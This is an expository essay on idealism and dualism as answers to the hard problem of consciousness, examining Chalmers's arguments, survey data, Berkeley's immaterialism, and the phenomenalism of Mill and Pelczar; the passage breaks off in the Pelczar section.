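# Idealism and Dualism as Answers to the Hard Problem of Consciousness

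## The hard problem and the views that answer it

The hard problem of consciousness is the question of why any physical process comes with experience. A neuroscientist could explain everything a brain does, from taking in information to moving the body, and the question would still seem open. Philosophers now defend versions of dualism and idealism as answers to it. Dualists hold that mind and matter are both real and that neither comes from the other. Idealists hold that reality is fundamentally mental, so they have to explain matter rather than derive experience from it. René Descartes gave dualism its best-known form in the seventeenth century, and George Berkeley did the same for idealism in the eighteenth. The rival view that consciousness is physical became the default among philosophers only around the 1950s.

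### Easy problems and the hard one

A mental state is phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like to be in it, a phrase that Thomas Nagel made standard in a 1974 essay about bats. For example, there is something it is like for a person to feel pain, see red or regret a decision. Phenomenal consciousness, also called experience, is different from being awake, being able to report what one sees, and acting on purpose, which people also call "consciousness".

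In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), the philosopher David Chalmers used this distinction to separate the easy problems of consciousness from the hard one. The easy problems are to explain abilities such as telling stimuli apart, reporting one's own mental states, focusing attention and controlling behaviour. They are easy only by comparison. Chalmers guessed that working out the details would take a century or two, but we know what a solution would look like. Explaining an ability means finding a mechanism that performs it, which neuroscientists are good at.

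When a pin pricks a finger, receptors in the skin respond to the damage, and a reflex through the spinal cord pulls the hand away. The brain locates the injury, forms a memory that makes the person more careful with pins, and drives the muscles used to say "ouch". Suppose physiologists completed this account down to the last synapse. It would describe only what the nervous system does. But the pinprick also hurt, and the pain would appear in the account only as the topic of the person's report. The hard problem is to explain why all this activity hurts, when it seems that it could have happened with no feeling at all.

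Chalmers thinks this differs in kind from ordinary scientific ignorance. If someone accepts that DNA stores and transmits hereditary information but complains that nobody has explained how it is a gene, they have misunderstood the word, since a gene just is whatever does that job. But someone who accepts the whole story of the pinprick and asks why it hurts does not seem to have misunderstood anything. Chalmers raised the same complaint against the scientific theories of his day, such as Francis Crick and Christof Koch's proposal that brain oscillations at 35 to 75 hertz are the basis of consciousness. They proposed this partly because such oscillations might bind the colour and shape of an object into one representation. If they were right, we would know how binding works and which brain activity goes with experience, but we still would not know why binding feels like anything.

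### What physicalists claim

Physicalism is the view that everything concrete, including consciousness, is physical or consists wholly of what is physical. ("Concrete" excludes numbers and other abstract objects.) Mørch (2023), in *Non-physicalist Theories of Consciousness*, describes a dilemma about how to define "physical" that goes back to Carl Hempel. If the physical is whatever today's physics describes, physicalism is false, because today's physics is incomplete and partly wrong. If it is whatever a finished physics will describe, physicalism may be empty, because for all anyone knows a finished physics could include immortal souls. Mørch avoids the dilemma by defining a physical thing as one that physics, or a continuation of it, can describe and that is not mental at the basic level. The rest of this report uses "physical" in that sense.

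In this debate, something is fundamental when nothing more basic constitutes or explains it. One set of facts grounds another when the first makes the second obtain, so that the second is nothing over and above the first. Mørch illustrates the closely related notion of constitution with Michelangelo's *David*. The marble cannot have exactly that shape without the statue being there. Causation is a weaker relation, since the smoke a fire causes is something further. Physicalists claim that brain states are related to experiences as the marble is to the statue.

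Physicalists have good reasons for their view. Injuries, anaesthetics and LSD all change experience by changing the brain, and scans show detailed correlations between kinds of experience and kinds of brain activity. Human bodies also seem to move through physical causes alone, in which case a non-physical mind would have no effect on them. And scientists eventually found physical explanations for planets, diseases and life. Dualists who believe in laws linking brain and mind also expect the correlations, so these don't settle the question by themselves. But physicalism accounts for them more simply, with one kind of thing instead of two kinds and a law connecting them.

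### Three arguments against physicalism

The argument from structure and function generalises the pinprick. In the version that Chalmers (2003), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, gives, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Physical accounts explain only structure (how things are arranged in space and time) and function (what role things play in causing behaviour).
2. Someone could explain all of a brain's structure and function without explaining why there is experience.
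3. So physical accounts cannot explain experience.

To conclude that physicalism is false, one must add that whatever lacks a physical explanation is not itself physical.

The main physicalist reply draws on the history of biology. Daniel Dennett suggested that a vitalist, someone who believed in a special life force, might once have insisted on a "hard problem" of life, left over after biologists had explained growth and reproduction. Dennett thinks today's hard problem repeats that mistake. Chalmers answers that vitalists had a different doubt, about whether any mechanism could perform the functions of living things, and it went away once biochemists found the mechanisms. The life force was a hypothesis to explain what organisms do, so people could drop it when they had a better one. Pain is part of the data to be explained, not a hypothesis. This seems right about the vitalists, and it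 defeats the analogy, but it leaves open whether a physicalist could show by some other argument that the data are less than they appear.

The zombie argument starts from a thought experiment. A zombie, in the philosophers' sense, is a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a conscious person, with the same brain processes and the same behaviour but no experience. Hardly anyone thinks that zombies exist. The argument is about whether they could have existed:

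1. Zombies are conceivable: the description hides no contradiction, even on careful reflection.
2. If zombies are conceivable, they are metaphysically possible: there could have been a world, perhaps with other laws of nature, that contained them.
3. If zombies are metaphysically possible, experience is something over and above the physical.
4. So physicalism is false.

If brain states constituted experiences, they could not occur without those experiences in any possible world. The mere possibility of zombies would therefore be enough to show that brain states do not constitute experiences.

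Most physicalists who resist this argument accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible. They compare the case to water. Before modern chemistry, a person could coherently suppose that water was not H2O, yet water is H2O and, as Saul Kripke argued, could not have been anything else. Perhaps pain and a certain brain state are likewise one thing under two concepts. Chalmers replies that the two cases differ in how we could know the identity. Given a complete physical description of the world, an ideal reasoner could work out that water is H2O by finding out which stuff fills the lakes and falls as rain, but could not work out that some brain state hurts. The physicalist therefore has to accept the identity of pain and the brain state as a brute fact. Elsewhere in science, Chalmers says, we call a connection that follows from nothing deeper a fundamental law, and laws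 connect distinct things.

The physicalist David Papineau replies that identities never need explaining. Brian Loar, also a physicalist, grants that the identity is brute and attributes its seeming to need explanation to the peculiar nature of our concepts of experience. The dispute then comes down to whether accepting one unexplained identity is a smaller commitment than adding a new basic ingredient to the world. That is a judgement about overall theory, on which reasonable people differ. But a physicalist who accepts the brute identity has also stopped deriving experience from matter, so the complaint that dualists merely posit what they ought to explain applies to this kind of physicalist too.

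Frank Jackson's 1982 knowledge argument is about Mary, a scientist who has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour vision. One day she leaves and sees a red rose.

1. Before she leaves, Mary knows all the physical facts about seeing red.
2. She does not know what it is like to see red, and she learns this when she sees the rose.
3. So some facts about seeing red are not physical facts.

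Nagel had already argued that no amount of physiology would tell us what it is like to be a bat. Humans can see red, so Mary's case avoids the objection to Nagel that our brains simply cannot imagine sonar.

The best-known reply is that Mary gains an ability rather than a new fact. She can now recognise red by looking, imagine it and remember it, much as someone who has read all about bicycles can then learn to ride one. But her discovery seems to be something that can be true or false. She might have spent years guessing what red looked like and found on leaving that she was wrong, and an ability can't be right or wrong in that way. Physicalists who use the water model can say instead that Mary learns an old fact under a new concept. That is more plausible, but it brings back the brute identity.

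### Deriving, denying, or starting with experience

These arguments leave a few positions open. A philosopher can keep trying to derive experience from matter, hoping that a future science will close the gap. Or they can deny that there is anything to derive, arguing that once scientists have explained detection, withdrawal and report, they have explained everything about the pinprick. Or they can count experience among the basic constituents of the world and build a theory on that basis.

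Denial has gained some support from psychology. Berent (2024), in *Consciousness isn't "hard"*, argues that the intuitions behind the hard problem come partly from biases in how people think about minds, and that in some experiments people treat consciousness as bodily. *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Nonphysical Nature of Consciousness* (2025) reports a survey in which laypeople generally attributed physical properties to digestion but gave mixed answers about consciousness. If a bias produces the intuition that mind and body are distinct, the intuition is poor evidence that they are. But Chalmers has a fair answer to anyone who wants to go further and explain experience away. Explaining why people talk about experience removes the reason to believe in it that we get from listening to others, but each person still has a reason from their own experience, such as being in pain.

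Among the views that start with experience, dualism adds the least to the physicalist's picture. It leaves physical things as they were, adds experience as a further fundamental feature of the world, and connects the two with basic laws. Panpsychists hold that experience pervades the physical world, so that even fundamental particles may have a very simple form of it. They then have to explain how tiny experiences could combine into one human mind. Idealism is the view that mental facts ground all concrete facts. As Chalmers points out in *Idealism and the Mind-Body Problem*, this is the definition of physicalism with "physical" replaced by "mental". A panpsychist is also an idealist if they think that particles have only mental properties at bottom and that these ground everything else, but not if they think that space and time are basic and non-mental.

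Idealists disagree about whether physical things depend on how they appear. Anti-realist idealists say they do. On their view, a table's being in the room consists in observers having, or being in a position to have, the right sort of table experiences, and there is no further fact about the table. Realist idealists think the table exists whether or not it appears to anyone. They also claim that the things that play the roles physicists describe are, in their inner nature, minds or experiences.

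Anti-realist idealists tend to begin with doubts about how anyone could know a world beyond appearances. Realist idealists tend to begin with the hard problem and the thought that physics describes the structure of matter but leaves its intrinsic nature open. The common objection that idealism makes the world a kind of illusion applies at most to the anti-realist version. Chalmers observes that philosophers have examined the realist version much less.

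### How many philosophers hold these views

The figures people usually cite come from the 2020 PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism* (2003, last revised October 2025), 51% of respondents accepted or leaned towards materialism (also called physicalism) about consciousness, 22% dualism and 8% panpsychism. The question did not offer idealism as an answer. The entry's 7% figure for idealism comes from a different question, about whether there is an external world, where the other answers were scepticism and non-sceptical realism. An idealist who is also a realist about the external world would have had trouble choosing between idealism and non-sceptical realism, so 7% may be a poor measure of idealism about consciousness.

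Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, give the full results. The 51% for materialism is the sum of three answers:

- functionalism, on which an experience is a state with certain causes and effects (33%);
- the identity theory, on which it is a particular kind of brain state (13%);
- eliminativism, on which there is no such thing (4.5%).

On a separate question, 62% of respondents said there is a hard problem of consciousness and 30% said there is not. On zombies, 37% thought them conceivable but impossible, 24% possible and 16% inconceivable. Many philosophers must therefore accept the hard problem and remain physicalists. The water model also has more supporters than either of its rivals. Only 23% of the philosophers invited completed the survey, and the list covered mainly those who publish in English.

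Later surveys asked different groups different questions. *A survey of views about infant consciousness* (Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, 2026) asked 247 attendees of two 2025 conferences which theories of consciousness they found most promising, and let them choose several. Panpsychist theories got 15%, illusionist theories (on which experience only seems to exist) 14%, and dualist and idealist theories 7% each. Among the 72 philosophers, idealism got 11% and dualism 6%, but that is eight people against four, too small a difference to show a reversal.

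Neuroscientists are further from consensus about the mind than their textbooks suggest. Navarro-Peña, Arrondo and colleagues surveyed 2,657 of them in the spring of 2025 for *Divergent philosophical commitments in neuroscience* (2026). While 64% agreed that all mental activity is reducible to the functioning of the brain, 37% agreed that a human being is composed of two realities, one physical and one mental, so some must have agreed with both. 38% thought that neuroscience can or will solve the hard problem. Only about 1.4% of those invited responded, so the survey is better evidence of how loosely people hold such views than of how common the views are.

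### What a view owes if it does not derive experience

In 1995 Chalmers proposed treating experience as basic, as physicists treat mass or electric charge. Nineteenth-century physicists could not explain electromagnetism in mechanical terms, so James Clerk Maxwell and others took charge and electromagnetic forces to be basic too. Chalmers admits that a theory that treats experience this way does not explain why experience exists, and adds that physics does not explain why matter exists either.

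The comparison with charge is fair up to a point, but it also sets a standard. Physicists accepted charge because it let them write exact laws and predict a great deal, not because mechanics had failed. A view that has stopped trying to derive experience still has explaining to do. A dualist presumably needs laws that specify which brain states go with which experiences, and some account of how a felt pain could make a hand move. An idealist has a different task that may be harder, which is to start from experience alone and explain a world where the pin is still in the drawer when nobody is looking.

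## Berkeley: physical things as ideas in minds

George Berkeley, an Irish philosopher and later a bishop, answered the question about the pin in the drawer by saying that some mind always perceives it. He set out his view in *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710). The book was poorly received, so he presented the view again in *Three Dialogues between Hylas and Philonous* (1713), where Philonous speaks for Berkeley and Hylas defends the existence of matter until he has no arguments left.

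On the title page of the *Dialogues*, Berkeley says that he wants to demonstrate the reality of human knowledge, the incorporeal nature of the soul and the immediate providence of God, against sceptics and atheists. He opposed the theory, held by John Locke among others, that material things outside the mind cause ideas in us that represent them. Berkeley thought this theory led straight to scepticism, because nobody could compare an idea with the thing it represents. He was not answering the hard problem, but his alternative bears on it. If material things consist of experiences, nobody has to explain how matter produces experience.

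### Spirits and ideas

Berkeley holds that only two kinds of thing exist, spirits and ideas. A spirit is a mind, something that perceives, thinks and wills. An idea, in his sense, is whatever a mind immediately perceives, such as a patch of green, a felt roughness or an image in the imagination, rather than a thought or a theory. Only spirits act, and a spirit exists by perceiving. An idea exists only while some spirit perceives it, which Berkeley expresses as *esse est percipi*, "to be is to be perceived".

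On Berkeley's view, a cherry tree is a collection of ideas: green and brown shapes, a rustling sound, roughness under the hand, the sourness of the fruit. We find that these go together, so we give them one name. Other philosophers supposed that a material substance lay beneath the qualities and supported them. Berkeley replied that "support" obviously did not mean here what pillars do for a building, and he thought nobody could say what else it meant.

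Hylas objects that Berkeley's argument against matter also counts against spirits. Berkeley admits that we have no idea of a spirit, because ideas are passive and cannot resemble something active. Hylas therefore suggests dropping spirits along with matter and saying that the gardener is a system of floating ideas. Berkeley replies that the gardener is directly aware of herself as the one thing that both sees the leaves and hears them rustle, and that a colour cannot hear a sound. A generation later, David Hume held roughly the view Hylas suggests, that the self is just a bundle of perceptions. Berkeley seems right that something has to account for one person both seeing and hearing the tree, but he has not shown that it must be a substance, since the perceptions may be joined directly to each other.

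### The argument that the tree is an idea

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Berkeley*, the starting point of his attack on matter is a very short argument from section 4 of the *Principles*. Applied to the tree, it runs:

1. The tree is something we perceive by the senses.
2. We perceive by the senses nothing but our own ideas.
3. No idea can exist unperceived.
4. So the tree cannot exist unperceived.

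Locke's side can dispute even the seemingly obvious claim that we perceive the tree, on the grounds that "perceive" changes its meaning between the steps of the argument. On this view, the gardener perceives her ideas directly and the tree indirectly, through the ideas it causes, much as someone looking at a statue of Julius Caesar can be said to see Caesar. Philonous answers that a person who had never heard of Caesar would see the same colours and shapes, so an informed viewer gets from the marble to Caesar by memory and reasoning, not sight. In the same way, we strictly hear only a sound, and past experience suggests that a coach is passing.

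This reply succeeds in showing that on Locke's theory we infer the tree rather than strictly see it. But people infer the existence of many things they can't see, often correctly. Unless Berkeley can show that the inference to the tree is unjustified, he has not shown that there is no tree behind the ideas.

The claim that no idea can exist unperceived is still defensible if "idea" means something like a sensation, since nobody thinks there are pains that no one feels. But Berkeley's argument then depends almost entirely on the claim that we perceive only ideas, which implies that what the gardener sees when she looks at the tree is in the same category as a pain.

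Berkeley argues for this partly from cases close to pain. Someone who holds a hand too near a fire feels intense heat and pain as one sensation. The pain is not in the fire, so neither is the heat. A burning coal tears the flesh as a pin does, and since nobody supposes there is anything like pain in the pin, nobody should suppose there is anything like felt heat in the coal. He then argues from variation in how things appear. The same bowl of water feels cool to a hot hand and warm to a cold one, and it can't be both. The cherry tree's leaves look one colour to the naked eye and another under a microscope, and the tree looks small from the gate and large from beneath.

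Many philosophers of the time accepted this reasoning for colour, taste and warmth but held that size, shape and motion belonged to matter itself. Berkeley's best reply is that apparent size and shape vary just as much as apparent colour. He adds that nobody can picture a shape without giving it some colour or other sensory quality, so if colours exist only in minds, shapes must too.

Yet Berkeley concedes in the *Principles* that variation does not so much prove that an outward object has no colour or size as that our senses don't tell us which colour or size is the true one. Variation may not prove even that. A tree of constant height should look smaller from the gate than from beneath, so a believer in matter would expect its appearance to change. It doesn't follow that the gardener is looking at something small. In the case of the fire, "heat" may refer to two things, a feeling and the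 state of the coal that causes it.

Hylas also raises probably the most serious objection to the claim that we perceive only ideas. He distinguishes the act of perceiving, which is in the mind, from the object perceived, which need not be. The gardener's seeing would then be in her mind, but the green would belong to the tree. Philonous replies that perception involves no act. The gardener can choose to turn her head, but not what colour she then sees. That is true, but the objection doesn't need an act of will. It needs only a distinction between being aware of something and the thing one is aware of, which could hold even if the awareness is entirely passive.

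He does better when he applies the distinction to pain, where it is hard to separate the hurting from the feeling of it. But seeing a tree may not be like being in pain, since the gardener at least seems to experience something in front of her. So Berkeley has not established that we perceive only ideas, and a philosopher who thinks we see trees directly can reject his argument here. It is much stronger against those who, like Locke, had already accepted that premise.

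### Whether ideas could be copies of matter

A defender of Locke can reply that although ideas exist only in minds, they might still be copies of things outside them. Berkeley answers that "an idea can be like nothing but an idea", now known as his likeness principle. He asks whether the supposed originals can be perceived. If they can, they are ideas. If not, what sense does it make to say that a colour resembles something invisible, or that hardness resembles something no one could touch? Philonous adds that the gardener's ideas of the tree change with every step she takes, while the material tree is supposed to stay the same, so it's unclear which of her ideas would be the copy.

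Interpreters disagree about what the likeness principle is for. *Why Can An Idea Be Like Nothing But Another Idea?* connects it with Berkeley's theory of representation, on which an idea represents its object by resembling it. *Resemblance, Representation and Scepticism* instead treats it as a premise about matter itself, meant to show that matter cannot have qualities like those we perceive.

On the reading about representation, the principle has little force, because things can represent without resembling. Smoke indicates fire but looks nothing like it. Berkeley can hardly deny this, since on his own theory of vision the gardener can tell from how the tree looks how it would feel if she walked over and touched it. He says that the ideas of sight and touch are entirely different in kind, and that we learn to pass from one to the other in the same way that we learn what words mean.

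On the reading about matter, the best reply is that two things can share a structure without sharing any quality. A contour map has the structure of a hill without being steep. Similarly, if the gardener's tree looks twice as tall as the wall, there could be unperceived things that stand in the same ratio. Berkeley could fairly ask what those things are, since every height we can picture is something seen or felt. But there could be an answer that we can't picture.

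So the likeness principle still holds for qualities, such as the way red looks, but fails for structure. Its claim about qualities fits modern science quite well. As Mørch points out, the physical property that makes an apple red is a tendency to reflect some wavelengths of light and absorb others, which is little like the red we experience.

### The tree nobody thinks of

In both books Berkeley offers to stake everything on a challenge. If you can so much as conceive of a tree existing outside every mind, he will give up. Hylas thinks this is easy and imagines a tree in a solitary place with nobody there to see it. Philonous points out that Hylas is thinking of it. The argument is roughly this:

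1. To conceive of a tree existing outside every mind, you must conceive of a tree that nobody conceives of.
2. Any tree you conceive of is a tree that somebody conceives of, namely you.
3. So you cannot conceive of a tree existing outside every mind.

The argument confuses thinking of a particular tree with thinking that some tree exists. The gardener can suppose that somewhere in Siberia there is a cherry tree that no one has ever thought about, without picking out any particular tree. Similarly, there are surely whole numbers that nobody will ever think of, although nobody can give an example.

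The argument would also prove too much. The same steps would lead the gardener to conclude that other people exist only in her mind, since she cannot conceive of a person existing without thinking of that person. Yet Berkeley firmly believes that other people exist in their own right. It is odd that he relied so heavily on this argument, the weakest of the three.

Even without the trick, Berkeley can still ask what we mean when we say that a tree exists while no one perceives it, once we set aside everything about how it looks, feels, sounds and tastes. A believer in matter can answer that something is there with a certain mass and arrangement, which would cause the usual experiences in anyone who came near. Berkeley would reply that this answer describes what the thing does without telling us what it is.

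Berkeley also has a more modest argument, which does not try to show that matter is impossible. Dreams show that we can have ideas of trees with no tree present. A mind in a world with no bodies could therefore have exactly the gardener's experiences, in the same order and just as vivid. It would have every reason she has to believe in a material tree. Nor would a material tree help explain her experiences, Berkeley says, because believers in matter admit that they cannot understand how a body could produce an idea in a mind. That admission is as close as he comes to the hard problem, and he uses it as an argument against matter rather than treating it as a puzzle to solve.

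The obvious reply is that a material tree explains a great deal even if we don't know how it affects minds. If the tree stood there the whole time the gardener was at lunch, that would explain why she comes back to the same branches, with a little more blossom on the ground. Berkeley agrees that something outside her must explain this, but says it is God.

### What God does

Berkeley anticipates the objection that, on his view, a tree stops existing when the gardener goes inside and exists again when she returns. He answers that some mind must perceive the tree, but it need not be hers, and God perceives it while she is away. Hylas suggests a simpler solution, that a thing exists so long as someone could perceive it. Philonous rejects this because anything that someone could perceive is an idea, and an idea exists only when someone actually perceives it. As A. C. Grayling puts it in *Berkeley's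 Argument for Immaterialism*, Berkeley thinks that the physical world is independent of finite minds, but not of Mind.

Philonous makes this a proof of God. Most people, he says, believe that God perceives everything because they already believe in God. He argues in the other direction. The tree exists when no human perceives it, and it can exist only in a mind, so another mind must perceive it. The weak premise is that the tree exists when no human perceives it. Philonous says he finds by experience that things are independent of his mind, but he finds only that he can't choose what he sees when he opens his eyes. That suggests something else causes his ideas. It doesn't show that the tree existed during lunch, because God could have given the gardener ideas of the tree in the morning and again in the afternoon, with no tree in between.

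The argument from order is better. The gardener perceives the tree whether or not she wants to, so something must cause her perceptions. Berkeley thinks the cause can't be other ideas, which do nothing, or matter, which he has rejected, so it must be a spirit. The size and regularity of the world suggest that this spirit is very powerful and wise. A critic can question the step from "we never perceive any power in ideas" to "ideas have no power", and can doubt that wills are the only causes. But the argument offers an explanation of the order in our experiences, and Chalmers thinks the lack of one is the most important objection to views that build the world out of possible experiences. An idealist who doesn't appeal to God would need a different explanation.

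On this account, the laws of nature are the rules by which God produces ideas in us. We learn them from experience and use them to plan. A gardener knows that if she waters a tree it will look healthier, but strictly speaking, the watering does not cause this. Berkeley holds that one idea can be a sign of another but never its cause. The fire we see, for example, is a sign that warns us of the pain we will feel if we get too close.

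Berkeley considers the objection that a tree's roots, sap and vessels seem pointless, since God could make the leaves green without them. The same objection applies to animals, and to a watch, whose hands God could move with the case empty. Berkeley answers that God needs the inner parts only to produce these effects according to general rules. These rules let us read nature, as we can read words because they combine a few letters in regular ways. A gardener who finds rotted roots under a wilting plant can learn from them what to expect and what to do, although on this view the rot didn't cause the wilting.

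Scientists can therefore work much as before. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Berkeley*, he admired the scientific achievements of his day and did not dispute their predictive power. Nobody feels the Earth move, but Berkeley takes the claim that it moves to mean that we would see it move like one of the planets if we were at a suitable distance from it and the Sun. It is much less clear whether an idealist can account for the whole of physics in this way, and not merely reinterpret what physicists have already found.

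Berkeley can also tell a real tree from an imaginary one. When the gardener pictures the tree indoors, the image is faint and she can change it at will, even covering it with blossom in November. The tree she sees is vivid and steady, and she can't alter it by wishing. Dreams are sometimes vivid, but they don't connect with what happens before and after them. Illusions involve a mistaken prediction. A straight stick in the pond looks bent, and she is right about how it looks, but she would be wrong to expect it to feel bent.

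Mørch describes the physical world on Berkeley's view as "a kind of illusion". Berkeley denied this, and his spokesman Philonous claims to be turning ideas into things rather than things into ideas. He has a point, because the cherry tree passes every test by which anyone could distinguish a real tree from an illusory one. The objector's remaining complaint is that the tree does not exist outside every mind, but whether it does is the question under dispute.

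### The brain as one more idea

In the Second Dialogue, Hylas tries to explain where ideas come from. He says the soul resides in some part of the brain. External objects act on the sense organs, the nerves carry the motion to the brain, and the traces it leaves there give the soul its ideas. Apart from the soul, this is close to what people say now. Light reflected from the cherry tree reaches the gardener's eyes, signals travel to her visual cortex, and she sees the tree.

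Philonous asks whether we can perceive the brain, and Hylas agrees that we can. The brain is then an idea, or a collection of ideas, and exists only in a mind, as the tree does. So when Hylas claims that the brain causes all our ideas, he is claiming that one idea causes all the others, and he has nothing left to cause the brain. Hylas replies that he means a brain he merely imagines, but what people imagine is in the mind too. Philonous adds that the theory could never have satisfied anyone, because no one can see how a motion in the nerves could be connected to a sensation of colour.

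This last remark resembles the hard problem. Berkeley doesn't look for the connection Hylas wants, because on his view there is none. The hard problem is to explain why a physical process in the gardener's head comes with experience, which presupposes that the process exists apart from all experience. If the brain is itself made of experiences, there is no such process. But the argument depends on Berkeley's earlier case that whatever we perceive is an idea. A physicalist who rejects that case can accept that we know brains through experience but deny that they consist of it.

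Berkeley still has to explain why a blow to the head makes the gardener see double, and why experience follows the state of the brain so closely. He answers that we are "chained to a Body", meaning that by a law of our nature, changes in the nervous parts of the body go with changes in sensation. Since the body is a set of ideas, this law links two sets of ideas, as with the fire and the burn. A surgeon who could watch the gardener's brain would have one set while the gardener had the other. So Berkeley would expect the correlations that physicalists cite, but only in the sense that he can add a law for each of them.

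Almost nobody sees a living brain, however. While the gardener looks at her tree, the brain events that go with her experience are, for Berkeley, ideas that only God has. Berkeley's account of the mind and brain therefore depends on what God's ideas are like, just as his account of the unwatched tree does.

### What it costs to rely on God

Berkeley explains physical things such as trees by positing an infinite mind. This adds little for someone who already believes in God on other grounds, but anyone else has to accept a new entity. Graham Oppy argues that idealists accept everything naturalists accept, including planets, rivers and sofas, and then add a supernatural mind and its contents. Taylor, in *Idealism*, a review of a collection with the same name, replies that naturalists must treat spacetime, properties and sets as basic, whereas idealists need only minds.

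Taylor is right that someone who builds sofas out of experiences doesn't have to add them as a further kind of thing. But the count seems to favour idealism too much. Minds have properties as well, and if the naturalist needs sets for mathematics, the idealist presumably does too. One kind of thing can also contain a lot of detail. Berkeley has to account for every fact about every unwatched tree, and he puts them all in God's mind, so simplicity doesn't clearly favour either side.

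It is harder to say what God's idea of the tree is like. Hylas objects that if God has all the ideas we receive, God must suffer our pains. Berkeley answers that God understands what pain is but doesn't feel it, and has no sensations at all. The gardener's idea of the tree is a green shape seen from one side, at a certain distance. If God has no sensations, then God's idea of the tree isn't a view of it from anywhere, and it's doubtful whether it is green in the way hers is. So the tree that continues to exist while she is at lunch is not the collection of sensations that Berkeley said the tree was.

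Berkeley distinguishes between a natural state of things, created in time, and an eternal original, or archetype, in God's mind. He uses the archetype to explain how two people can see the same tree, although each has only their own ideas. But this leaves changing ideas in our minds and a fixed original that we never perceive, an arrangement he called hopeless when Locke's original was material. His remaining advantage is that our ideas and the original are both mental, so one might in principle resemble the other. If God's ideas are so unlike sensations, though, it isn't obvious that our ideas do resemble them.

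Berkeley could say instead that the tree's existence during lunch consists in God's intention to show it to anyone who looks. Some of his remarks on the creation suggest this view. When Hylas asks how things could have been created if they were all in God's mind from eternity, Philonous says that things begin to exist, as far as we are concerned, when God decrees that creatures shall be able to perceive them. This view avoids the question of what God sees, but it is hard to reconcile with Berkeley's insistence that being perceivable is not enough for existence.

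It is also unclear how one spirit puts ideas into another. Berkeley says we understand this from our own case, because we call up images at will. But those images are in our own minds, and the gardener has never directly produced an idea in anyone else's. When she waves to a neighbour, Berkeley says, her will extends only to the motion of her arm, and whether the neighbour sees anything depends wholly on God. So we have no example of the kind of causation his system depends on. Berkeley complained that nobody could explain how a body acts on a mind, and a critic can say much the same about God acting on the gardener. He has some reply, since God and the gardener are at least both spirits and an omnipotent being presumably gets what it wills, but this doesn't explain how God's will produces ideas in her.

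### Foster and Robinson

A few recent idealists have kept God in their theories. Chalmers counts the British philosophers John Foster and Howard Robinson as Berkeleyan idealists, who take both a divine mind and human minds to be fundamental.

Foster called his position phenomenalistic idealism. In a 2008 book he argued that the physical world fundamentally consists in the organisation of human sensory experience, which makes it appear to us, systematically, as if there were such a world. God ordains that organisation, and Foster thought this makes the result a real world rather than a shared hallucination. On this account the cherry tree is there during lunch because God's order for our experience includes it. God doesn't need to have a sensory view of the tree, so the worry about God's ideas is less pressing. But the unwatched tree is then only a feature of how experience is arranged, which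 is closer to the view Philonous rejected than to the one he defended.

Robinson asks what matter is supposed to be. Physicists describe things by what they do. An electron's charge, for example, is a matter of how it attracts and repels other charged things, and their charge is defined in the same way. If that is all there is to matter, Robinson argues, we have no real conception of what is doing the attracting and repelling, whereas we know what an experience is by having one. This is a better version of Berkeley's challenge about meaning because it doesn't depend on the claim that we perceive only ideas. But it shows at most that physics leaves something out. Matter could have a nature we don't know, or experience could be hidden inside it, and neither possibility requires a God who arranges what the gardener sees.

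## Idealism without God

Philonous rejected the suggestion that a thing exists so long as someone could perceive it. A century and a half later, John Stuart Mill built a theory on that suggestion. In *The Psychological Theory of the Belief in an External World*, a chapter of his 1865 book on the philosopher William Hamilton, he defined matter as "a Permanent Possibility of Sensation". Philosophers call this view phenomenalism. It offers an idealist a way to hold that a table in an empty room still exists, without supposing that God perceives it.

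### Mill's account of the unwatched table

Mill considers a sheet of white paper lying on a table. When he goes into another room he no longer has any sensations of it, but he believes it is still there. He says this belief is only that he would have the sensations again if he went back, and that this has been true at every moment since he left. On this view, Calcutta would still exist if all its inhabitants died, because a visitor to the riverbank would still have the sensations of a city.

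Mill means the possibilities that experience entitles us to count on, which he calls "conditional certainties". They come in groups, so someone who sees the table can expect it to feel hard and to make a noise when she knocks on it. They also change when no one is observing them. If a fire burns down while the household sleeps, a possibility of warmth disappears. Different people share them too. Two people at the table have different sensations, but each could have had much the same sensations as the other by changing places.

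According to Mill, this permanence, independence and publicity are all that ordinary people mean by an external world. He thinks philosophers add a hidden substance because we have one name for the sensations and another for the lasting possibilities, and a separate name suggests a separate thing. This may be how the belief arose, but it shows only that people could have come to believe in material substance even if there were none. Mill's analysis also leaves out an explanation that most people would give, that they would see the table if they went back because it is still there. On his view this explains nothing, because "it is still there" just means that they would see it.

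### The explanatory objection

Chalmers distinguishes weak from strong phenomenalists. Both hold that facts about tables consist in facts about possible experiences, but weak phenomenalists allow that something else may lie behind those facts, while strong phenomenalists deny it. Only strong phenomenalism is a form of idealism, and it is the target of the explanatory objection.

A table looks rectangular from above and lopsided from the door. It will look the same tomorrow unless someone leaves a wet cup on it, and then the ring will be visible from both places. Countless truths like these fit together just as if a single object produced them, and most of us think one does. The strong phenomenalist can't say this, because on this view the table consists of those truths and so can't also produce them. Each truth is then basic, and their agreement has no explanation. Chalmers concludes that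 the theory is extraordinarily complex and that we should reject it for the reasons we usually prefer simple theories.

A phenomenalist could refuse to explain the agreement. In *Michael Pelczar, Phenomenalism*, a review of a book discussed below, Riley (2023) thinks Mill does this. On Riley's reading, phenomenalists observe regularities in our sensations and use them, but don't claim to know why they occur. This position is consistent, but if we can't know what lies behind the regularities, we can't know that nothing does. Riley's Mill is therefore at most a weak phenomenalist, not an idealist.

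Chalmers prefers a related view on which a physical thing is, roughly, whatever normally causes the relevant appearances. This view explains why the appearances agree, but it leaves open what the cause is, and the cause need not be mental. Fumerton (2025), in *Phenomenalism or the Causal Theory of Objects*, likewise asks whether a causal theory of objects is more plausible than phenomenalism.

### Pelczar's potentials for experience

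Michael Pelczar is the leading contemporary phenomenalist. In *Sensorama* (2015) he argued that a relatively small subset of the truths about possible experience, corresponding to the laws of nature and the universe's starting conditions, makes the rest true. Chalmers replies that even this subset is enormous, because for a phenomenalist a law holds only if it would seem to hold however anyone looked. Pelczar concedes that complexity is a disadvantage but thinks that theories with a separate material world have worse problems.

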